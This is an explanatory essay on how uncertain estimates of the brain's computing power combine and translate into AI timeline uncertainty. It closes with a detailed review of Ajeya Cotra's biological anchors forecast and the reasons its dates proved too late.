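Carlsmith's ranges for the synapse count and the pulse rate each span one order of magnitude, and his range for the FLOP per pulse spans two. Multiplying all the low values and all the high values therefore gives a range of four orders of magnitude.

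If the three ranges were 90% ranges and their errors were independent, a combined range of four orders of magnitude would be too wide. The product would fall at the bottom of that range only if all three factors were at their lowest, and the chance that all three are in their bottom 5% is one in 8,000. More often, one factor is too low while another is too high, and the errors partly cancel.

To find the right width, take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The variances of independent quantities add, so for lognormal factors the widths of the ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

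√(1² + 1² + 2²) = √6 ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude

The 90% range for the product is centred on 10^15 and runs from about 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. The factor with the widest range contributes most to this spread. Learning the exact number of synapses would narrow the product's range only to 2.2 orders of magnitude, whereas learning the exact FLOP per pulse would narrow it to 1.4.

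The calculation no longer holds if the factors share errors. An analyst who believes that brains are simpler than they look may pick a low value for every factor, and one who is impressed by biological detail may pick a high value for each. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the product would span 3.3 orders of magnitude, and if the factors were perfectly correlated, it would span the full four. Shared errors can occasionally offset each other. When researchers infer the firing rate from the brain's energy supply, assuming more synapses per neuron means that each pulse uses more energy, so the inferred rate is lower, which partly corrects for an overestimate of the synapse count.

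A wrong model causes larger errors, because the formula itself may leave something out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that counting pulses is the right method, and a 20% chance that a program must update every synapse once a millisecond, which would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The top of the 90% range then rises from 1.7 × 10^16 to about 6 × 10^17, and the range widens from 2.4 to 3.9 orders of magnitude. More precise measurements of synapses and firing rates would barely narrow the range, because the doubt is about which calculation to use them in.

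Carlsmith gives a 60% chance that the answer is between 10^13 and 10^17. If his three factor ranges were independent 90% ranges and the formula were certain, that chance would be better than 99%. The comparison is rough because he never described the factor ranges as 90% ranges, but much of the other 40% comes from the possibility that the basic method misses something or includes too much.

### What multiplied point estimates hide

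Many authors multiply one best guess for each factor and report the product. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the effect of this practice on a different calculation. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars, which suggests intelligent life should be common, and the absence of any sign of it. The usual argument relies on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.

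Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 inhabited ones on average, and the probability of its having none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its full range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

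Both calculations give an average of 100 inhabited stars, but in the second, a minority of crowded galaxies pulls the average far above the median, which is only about nine. Multiplying point estimates gave the right mean but a very wrong answer about whether an empty galaxy should surprise anyone, which was the question that mattered.

For the brain, the question is usually whether a machine has enough computing power. Multiplying the middle values of Carlsmith's three ranges gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. A machine with 10^17 FLOP/s has a hundred times that, but under his credences there is still a 25% chance that it is too small to run the kind of brain model he describes. The point estimate is a good median because his ranges are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but a median doesn't show how likely the machine is to fall short.

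Sandberg and colleagues also tried to recover the uncertainty in a literature that consists mostly of point estimates. They collected the published values for each factor in the Drake equation, picked one at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. The resulting distribution had a median of 100 civilisations and a mean of 53 million. It gave a 30% chance of fewer than one civilisation, even though most of the researchers whose values they used had published totals well above one.

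The main weakness of shuffling published inputs is that it gives discredited values the same chance as good ones. For the brain, the highest inputs among the synapse counts compared earlier are Merkle's 10^15 synapses, Kurzweil's 200 pulses per second and Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per pulse. Multiplied together, they give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 80 times Bostrom's total, which was the highest in that group. Nobody proposed this combination, and Lennie's energy calculation rules out the pulse rate. The method does, however, reveal disagreements over inputs that are hidden in the totals.

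### Drawing a distribution over the exponent

The Uncertain Future, a web application for forecasting AI, was an early attempt to get people to state their full uncertainty about the brain. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented it at a philosophy conference. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* criticizes most futurism for telling a single, specific story. To let users express their full uncertainty, the application broke the forecast into separate questions, with a probability distribution for each.

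One question asked how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain, perhaps at an abstract level. Users were asked to assume that human-level AI was definitely possible, because an earlier question had covered that. They answered by dragging a bell curve along a scale of exponents, so a curve centred on 15 meant a median of 10^15 operations per second. Using exponents avoided averaging the raw numbers, which can be misleading.

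Users who didn't know where to begin could load the makers' interpretation of a published view:

| Preset | Centre | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10^19.3 | 3 | about 10^14.4 to 10^24.2 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14.5 | 1 | about 10^12.9 to 10^16.1 |

The Bostrom preset is a bell curve centred on 2 × 10^19, a figure that Bostrom scaled up from the Blue Brain project and regarded as an upper bound. The curve therefore gives a 50% chance that the true figure is above his upper bound. It gives only a 22% chance that the figure is below 10^17, the top of the range he had started with. The preset's makers added the standard deviation themselves, because the passage they quoted from Bostrom gives a single number.

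Kurzweil's book gave a range of 10^14 to 10^15. The preset is centred on the middle of that range, but puts only a 38% probability on the true value falling within it.

A bell curve has only a centre and a width, and The Uncertain Future's FAQ included a question from users who wanted to add skewness or set the probability at each point. Carlsmith's credences, for example, extend much further above the median than below it, so no bell curve over the exponent reproduces them. The FAQ also included a more basic question about the problems to expect when people just make up probabilities.

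### How far to trust a wide interval

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A forecaster's 90% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value nine times out of ten. The physicists in Henrion and Fischhoff's study were poorly calibrated, even though they measured well-defined quantities with good instruments.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are more vulnerable to the same fault. They don't come from repeated measurements, which would show at least part of the error, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the method is right.

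An interval can cover many orders of magnitude and still be overconfident. Published totals for the Drake equation span about eleven orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8 civilisations, yet Sandberg and colleagues argue that authors' overconfidence has kept this spread too small. They estimate each factor's "log-uncertainty", the number of orders of magnitude that current knowledge leaves open. It is about 0.9 for the rate of star formation but 200 or more for the fraction of planets on which life arises, because the rate of the chemical steps involved depends exponentially on unknown sizes.

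How much to widen an expert's range depends on how often such ranges miss the true value. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, and the errors in the exponent follow a bell curve. A proper 90% range would then be 2.4 times as wide, so a range of four orders of magnitude should become nearly ten. But nobody can work out the right multiplier for estimates of the brain's computing power, because nobody knows the true figure to check the experts' ranges against.

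Widening every range is not a safe default either, because a range of 10^0 to 10^50 would always contain the right answer but wouldn't help anyone choose a computer. Extending Carlsmith's range above 10^21 conflicts with energy arguments that he found fairly strong, though not airtight. There is no comparable physical barrier below 10^13, because the efficiency of the best possible program is unknown. A reader who suspects that his range is overconfident therefore has more freedom to extend it downwards, towards the smaller amounts of computing power that a more efficient program might need.

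## Converting orders of magnitude into years

If the estimate for the brain is wrong, the horizontal line on the crossing-lines chart is at the wrong height, and the predicted date is off by the time the rising line takes to cover the difference. This is how Bostrom could write that a tenfold higher estimate would "merely add three to five years" to his upper date, though he didn't show the short calculation behind it.

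### The rule

Suppose that the computing power available to a project grows by a factor of R each year. It then gains g = log10(R) orders of magnitude a year. If the brain's work takes N FLOP/s and today's machine performs M, the wait is

T = log10(N / M) / g

Making N ten times larger adds exactly one to the logarithm, so it adds 1/g years to the wait, whatever the size of today's machine. The same reasoning converts a whole error bar:

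years of uncertainty = orders of magnitude of uncertainty ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude. At Bostrom's faster doubling time of 12 months, a tenfold error corresponds to 1/0.301, or 3.3 years. At his slower one of 18 months, machines gain 0.201 orders of magnitude a year, and the same error corresponds to 5.0 years.

His forecast dates roughly follow the rule. His lower and upper estimates are three orders of magnitude apart, so their dates should be 10 years apart at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. His actual dates are 11 and 16 years apart.

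### Choosing a growth rate

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, much more than the tenfold error for which Bostrom's "merely" may be fair. How many years that range represents depends on which quantity is growing.

The rates below for AI chips, chip sales and training compute come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI. The slower rate for graphics processors comes from an older Epoch AI dataset. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the two rates for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast was for 3.6-fold growth a year, and the actual growth was 10.7-fold a year.

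| What grows | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years for four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor performance per dollar, older data | 1.32× | 0.12 | 33 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 23 |
| Computing power, doubling every 18 months | 1.59× | 0.20 | 20 |
| Computing power, doubling every 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 13 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× | 0.40 | 10 |
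| Effective compute, 2020 forecast | 3.6× | 0.56 | 7 |
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× | 0.70 | 6 |
| Effective compute, later measurement | 10.7× | 1.03 | 4 |

The same error bar can convert to anywhere from 4 to 33 years, so two people who agree on an estimate of the brain's computing power and its error bar can still disagree about how much that uncertainty matters for AI timelines.

The growth rate of performance per dollar is the right one for estimating when a machine of a fixed price will match the brain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that rate is 36% to 66% a year, so four orders of magnitude would take between 18 and 30 years. The measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip alone, so a working computer may improve at a different rate.

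Training compute grows much faster because developers also spend more each year. This growth rate applies when the target is a total number of FLOP, such as the compute needed to train a system. At four- to sixfold growth a year, Epoch AI's 90% interval, four orders of magnitude take between five and seven years. The growth in chip sales applies to estimates of how many brain-equivalents the world's computers could run at once.

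Algorithmic efficiency matters when the training target assumes the algorithms of a particular year, because later algorithms may reach the same result with less compute. But a brain-equivalent estimate already assumes the right software, so adding algorithmic gains to the hardware rate would count them twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. That figure combines better software with cheaper hardware, so it measures the falling price of an existing ability rather than of a fixed number of FLOP/s.

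The rate for algorithms is also the least certain. One guess, from an Epoch AI newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, though the newsletter adds that this guess might change from day to day. Across that interval, four orders of magnitude take 2.4 to 13 years. Published estimates, including their error bars, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to measure because researchers often don't know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability. At its sixtyfold rate, four orders of magnitude would take 2.3 years.

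### What creep does to the date

If the estimate of the brain's computing power rises by c orders of magnitude a year while machines gain g, the gap closes at only g − c orders a year. Moravec's estimates show how large this effect can be. They rose from 10^12 operations a second in 1974 to 10^14 in 1997, or two orders in 23 years (0.087 a year). His 1974 chart of transistor prices showed a fall from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, or 0.2 orders a year. In 1974, AI researchers' machines performed about 10^6 operations a second, six orders short of his first estimate.

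- With a fixed estimate, the gap closes in 6 / 0.2 = 30 years, in 2004.
- With an estimate that keeps rising, it closes in 6 / (0.2 − 0.087) = 53 years, in 2027.

This is arithmetic on Moravec's numbers, not a forecast he made. It assumes that computing gets cheaper as fast as transistors did, that the budget stays the same, and that his estimate of the brain's computing power rises steadily until computers match it. The last assumption is the weakest, because it would put his estimate at about 4 × 10^16 by 2027, a figure he never proposed. If the estimate stopped rising at 10^14, the total gap would be eight orders of magnitude and would close in 40 years, in 2014.

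Upward creep in the estimate delays the date by more than downward creep at the same pace brings it forward. If Moravec's estimate had fallen at that pace, the gap would have closed in 21 years, nine years earlier than with a fixed estimate, whereas upward creep delays it by 23 years.

Creep also matters less when hardware improves quickly. Creep at Moravec's pace would double the wait for a fixed-price machine, if such machines improve as fast as today's AI chips, but would lengthen the wait for a training run by only about a seventh. A forecaster who uses synapse counts has little reason to allow for creep, because the median of those estimates has barely moved in three decades.

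### When growth slows or the money runs out

The rule assumes that machines gain the same number of orders of magnitude every year. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about another fifteen years. He thought that forecasters looking further ahead would have to ask what was physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates. His dates for 10^17 were 18 and 27 years away, both beyond that limit, so by his own standard they were less secure than the arithmetic makes them look.

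Falling budgets can stop growth in available computing power even while performance per dollar improves. Moravec recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second for some 35 years. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he explained that researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but only $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The thousandfold cut in budget cancelled a thousandfold gain in performance per dollar. A trend line based on the machines those researchers used would have been flat, and so would never have reached the brain's estimated computing power.

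*Trends in AI* estimates that training costs now grow 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. At the current pace, training compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in under six years, but the cost of a training run would grow about 1,300-fold, turning a $1 billion run into a $1.3 trillion one.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why this may not last. For a few years, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the newsletter, this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

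If spending levelled off after three years, training compute would have grown by 2.1 orders of magnitude by then. The other 1.9 would have to come from better chips, which would take 11 years, so the full four orders would take 14 years instead of six. A slowdown delays the late end of a forecast most, because training compute reaches the lower requirements before the slowdown starts.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that may end soon. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. There are economic reasons not to train for longer than that. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold, and four orders of magnitude would take seven years. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

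A slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The Epoch AI newsletter on algorithms reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gains grow with scale, a forecaster who lowers the growth in compute must also lower the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The evidence is limited because the experiments used far less compute than frontier models do.

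If computing power per dollar stops growing, hardware may never meet the estimated requirements. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 scenarios for copying a human brain in software. Each scenario used three inputs drawn at random: a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and an S-shaped curve for computing power per dollar, which follows past data and then levels off. Hardware never became good enough in 20% of the scenarios, or in 51% when the simulation used a different set of historical data.

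Sandberg's median dates for the two versions were 2064 and 2059, but they cover only the scenarios that succeed. The version with the earlier date is the more pessimistic one, because 51% of its scenarios fail and its median over all scenarios is therefore "never".

He called the levelling-off a pessimistic assumption, and also tried an exponential curve that never flattens. The exponential curve gave a median of 2115, half a century later than the S-shaped curve's median, because it followed the slow long-term trend and did not capture the faster growth after 2000. For 2100, the 90% interval of his S-shaped scenarios runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar, a range of 37 orders of magnitude and more than twice the spread of all the published estimates for the brain.

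### When the gap and the rate are both uncertain

Uncertainty about the growth rate stretches the late end of a forecast more than the early end, even if growth never slows. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and growth is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 orders a year, the wait is 40, 20 or about 13 years. The slowest rate lengthens the middle estimate by 20 years, while the fastest shortens it by only about seven.

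AI Impacts worked through the question of when hardware would perform as many computations as a human brain at the cost of a human worker. None of the quantities involved is known exactly.

1. The brain performs 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to the group's estimate from the brain's internal traffic.
2. A person earns roughly $100 an hour. A computer that runs for three years could therefore cost $2.6 million and still compete, so it must deliver between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar.
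3. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.
4. Performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.16 to 1.78 a year.

Hardware had already passed the target by a factor of about 7.5 in the most favourable case and was short of it by a factor of about 430 in the least favourable. Using the slow rate of 1.16, AI Impacts converted these gaps into a range from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The fast rate would give a range about a quarter as wide, from about 4 years in the past to 11 years in the future.

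The gap spans 3.5 orders of magnitude. Estimates of the brain's computing power account for 1.5 of them, and the price of hardware that people could already buy accounts for the other two. Much of the uncertainty in the date therefore did not come from neuroscience.

Combining the extreme values exaggerates the range, as it does with Carlsmith's factors. When AI Impacts used full probability distributions instead, the range was from 14 years ago to 22 years ahead. With a much wider set of estimates for the brain, it was from 31 years ago to 99 years ahead. Giving the narrower estimates 60% of the weight, AI Impacts put the chance that hardware had already passed the target at 30%, the chance that it would do so by 2040 at 45%, and the chance that it would do so later at 25%.

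### After hardware has passed part of the range

Once hardware passes part of an error bar, only the rest gives future crossing dates. If the range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and a machine of the chosen price already performs 10^15, two orders of magnitude remain. At the current rate of improvement for AI chips, these would take less than 12 years, compared with 23 for the whole range. The probability assigned to the lower half of the range becomes the probability that the machine is already powerful enough.

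Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, described hardware as partway through such a range. She priced the computing power in five published estimates for the brain and asked when each amount would cost $100 an hour, assuming that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. The last column repeats her calculation from 2015 onwards, using Epoch AI's current rate of 5.8 years per order of magnitude.

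| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | $100 an hour, four years per order | $100 an hour, 5.8 years per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | about 2009 | already passed |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2055 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2073 |

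Grace called this spread of dates a "half-century long haze". The slower rate hardly changes the early dates but adds 18 years to the last one.

A faster machine gives us evidence about the brain only through what people manage to do with it. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a certain machine is powerful enough for human-level AI and, independently, even odds that the right software would soon follow once a machine was powerful enough. That makes four equally likely combinations. If years pass without human-level AI, the forecaster can rule out only the combination in which the machine is powerful enough and the software follows soon. The other three remain equally likely, so the chance that the machine is powerful enough falls from a half to a third, as does the chance that the software follows soon.

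The result depends on how much the forecaster thought hardware mattered. A forecaster who was 90% confident that the software would soon follow would lower the chance that the machine is powerful enough from 50% to 9%. One who was only 10% confident would lower it to 47%. Grace made the same point without numbers, arguing that if we knew hardware had uneventfully passed the human level, we could rule out hardware being overwhelmingly important, and might then expect human-level AI later rather than sooner.

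This reasoning also assumes that AI researchers had access to the machine and tried to use it. In 2004 Moravec noted that several supercomputers could perform more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 figure for the brain, but none was available for robotics. If a record-breaking machine is used for other work, the fact that it hasn't produced AI is weak evidence that AI needs more computing power.

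If software arrives long after the hardware, the spare orders of magnitude of computing power can be used to run more copies of it or to run it faster. Sandberg calculated how many brain emulations $1 million could run when the first one became possible. In the scenarios where scanning or neuroscience arrived last, the most common results were below a thousand, but some were in the billions.

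## The biological anchors forecast and what went wrong with it

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), working from an estimate of the brain's computing power. She used the term to mean a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and drew on Carlsmith's research there. Moravec and Kurzweil had instead asked when a computer could run a mind, which takes much less computation than training one. Carlsmith noted in his summary for Coefficient Giving that brain figures play a different role in her work than in theirs.

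Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which she rounded to 2050. Many forecasters now think that is about twenty years too late. Most of the error seems to come from underestimating how fast the inputs to AI would grow, though the training requirement she derived from the brain may also have been too high.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough. She raised it tenfold for an AI system, to 10^16, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The rate is per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, the number an ordinary reader reads in a second.

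She then estimated the number of parameters, the values that a neural network adjusts as it learns. Most networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

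The compute needed for training follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K and α (about 0.8) come from how data requirements grow in existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that only predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that has to learn how to acquire new skills over months might need months of experience for each example.

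The brain figure enters this formula twice, because a model that performs more FLOP/s also has more parameters and so needs more training examples. If F is ten times larger, the number of examples grows about sixfold and training takes about 63 times as much compute. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. An error bar of four orders of magnitude on the brain figure therefore becomes seven or eight on training compute.

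Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her distributions for H cover nine orders of magnitude, from one second to 10^9 seconds (32 years), and training compute is proportional to H.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra derived the requirement in six ways, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right for the algorithms of 2020. The weights below are from her report. The middle estimates for the neural network and genome anchors are from a visual summary by Epoch AI, which Cotra commented on in detail. That summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

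| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
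| Neural network, long horizon | examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more compute than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the computation that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs while a person grows up. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machine learning needs much more data than people do. She estimated that the language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

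For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives her estimate as 10^45, 10,000 times higher.

The genome anchor assumes that developers can describe a large brain as compactly as the genome does, in about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra doubted it because mice have genomes about the same size as ours. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to quickly learn new skills such as games should have cost about $2.25 million. Developers could easily afford that, but nobody had produced such a model.

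She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other anchor's.

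She puts 35% of her weight on anchors with smaller requirements than the medium-horizon anchor and 35% on anchors with larger ones. If we ignore the overlap between anchors, the median requirement is the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate, about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The middle estimates of all six anchors span fourteen orders of magnitude.

### From a training run to a date

To turn the requirement into dates, Cotra forecast three trends. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

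- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run rises rapidly until 2025. It then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

After 2025, these trends add 0.12, 0.15 and about 0.12 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year, for a total of 0.39, or 2.5-fold annual growth. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth drops to 0.24 orders of magnitude a year.

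A simple calculation comes close to her median of 2052. The largest training runs around 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude short of 3 × 10^34. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, until 2049. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out both the rapid rise in spending before 2025, which would bring the date forward, and the ceilings on growth, which would push it back.

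The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The 10% and 90% points are more than seventy years apart, and most of that range falls after the median. Growth slows once the trends reach their ceilings, so the higher requirements take much longer to meet. Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, since it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, since researchers would have had time to find other routes.

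### The dates move earlier

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. As AI systems take over research tasks, algorithms and hardware improve faster, which produces better AI systems that take over more tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected it to take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. According to Alexander, this feedback moves the median from 2053 to 2043.

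A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) argued that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out this feedback. It was a real omission, but Alexander points out that the feedback has barely begun to affect progress, so it can't explain why AI has already progressed faster than she forecast. Including it also still gives a median of 2043, which he considers late.

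### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Alexander's February 2026 essay extends the comparison to Cotra. He finds that both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI measured about 200% a year, or threefold growth, and gives the same rate in its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

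The 3.6-fold annual growth rate listed earlier as the 2020 forecast for effective compute is actually a measured rate for physical compute. Alexander attributes the measurement to Epoch AI when he explains the comparison. Multiplying it by threefold progress in algorithms gives 10.7-fold growth in effective compute. Later in the essay, though, he writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth. Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025 was about 2.5-fold.

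Cotra had little evidence on algorithms and admitted she had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months.

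That pace is about 68% a year, more than twice the rate she used. She assumed slower progress because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Such a task might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander thinks she should have raised the rate instead. Matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the improvements for it. Later studies found much faster progress on harder tasks.

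A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra by saying that no other study of algorithmic progress existed, which is nearly right. She knew of one earlier paper, by Katja Grace, which covered six fields and implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, but she set it aside because most of it predated the boom in deep learning. The slower half of that range supports the rate she chose, so her estimate wasn't arbitrary, but it rested on very few observations.

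### How many years each rate was worth

The table repeats the simple calculation with different growth rates, keeping the requirement at 3 × 10^34 FLOP and the starting point at 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5× | 2049 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in her main source | 3.1× | 2043 |
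| Measured rate for physical compute only | 4.8× | 2037 |
| Measured rate for algorithms only | 5.6× | 2035 |
| Both measured rates | 10.7× | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithms brings the date forward by 14 years, about six of which come from Cotra's choice of a slower rate than her source's. This supports Alexander's view that algorithms were the largest error, though correcting physical compute alone brings the date forward by 12 years. The compute error is smaller than it appears in the table, because Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025 than afterwards.

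The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. The Epoch AI newsletter's guess is tenfold progress a year which, combined with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, would meet the requirement in 2027. The low end of its interval, twofold, would meet it in 2033, and the high end, fiftyfold, in 2025. Forecasters agree that 30% was too low but disagree about what should replace it.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes this to Epoch AI's growth rates, but they account for only part of the change. In a version of the model that gave 2040, they moved full automation of the economy to late 2034. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He got the lower figure by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then working out how much more compute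 would take them to 100%. With both changes, the central scenario reached full automation in 2028, and 2030 was the average across a range of scenarios.

The second change cuts the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, so Crox's work does not show that the biological anchors forecast erred only in its growth rates. The 2.5% estimate is a judgement, and Crox tried values from 1% to 10%.

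### What the critics had noticed

Two critics identified the weak point before there was data to show it. One of them, the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, it will eventually meet any requirement, however absurd. He added almost in passing that her forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things."

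Alexander never fully accepted the complaint about Moore's law, because every forecast takes some background conditions for granted, but he accepts the broader point that one or two inputs largely determined the result. The input that nostalgebraist treated as secondary turned out to matter more than the one he attacked.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key rates, such as how quickly compute prices halve and algorithms improve. He wanted each rate to have a probability distribution that changed over time.

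Cotra acknowledged the uncertainty in her growth rates by publishing an aggressive and a conservative version of the forecast alongside her best guess, and by letting readers change the inputs. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests treating the two versions as a 90% confidence interval for the median. But the probabilities in the best guess were based on a wide distribution for the requirement and fixed paths for growth. Alexander thinks that distributions for the growth rates would have shown how much the forecast depended on them and given more weight to very early dates.

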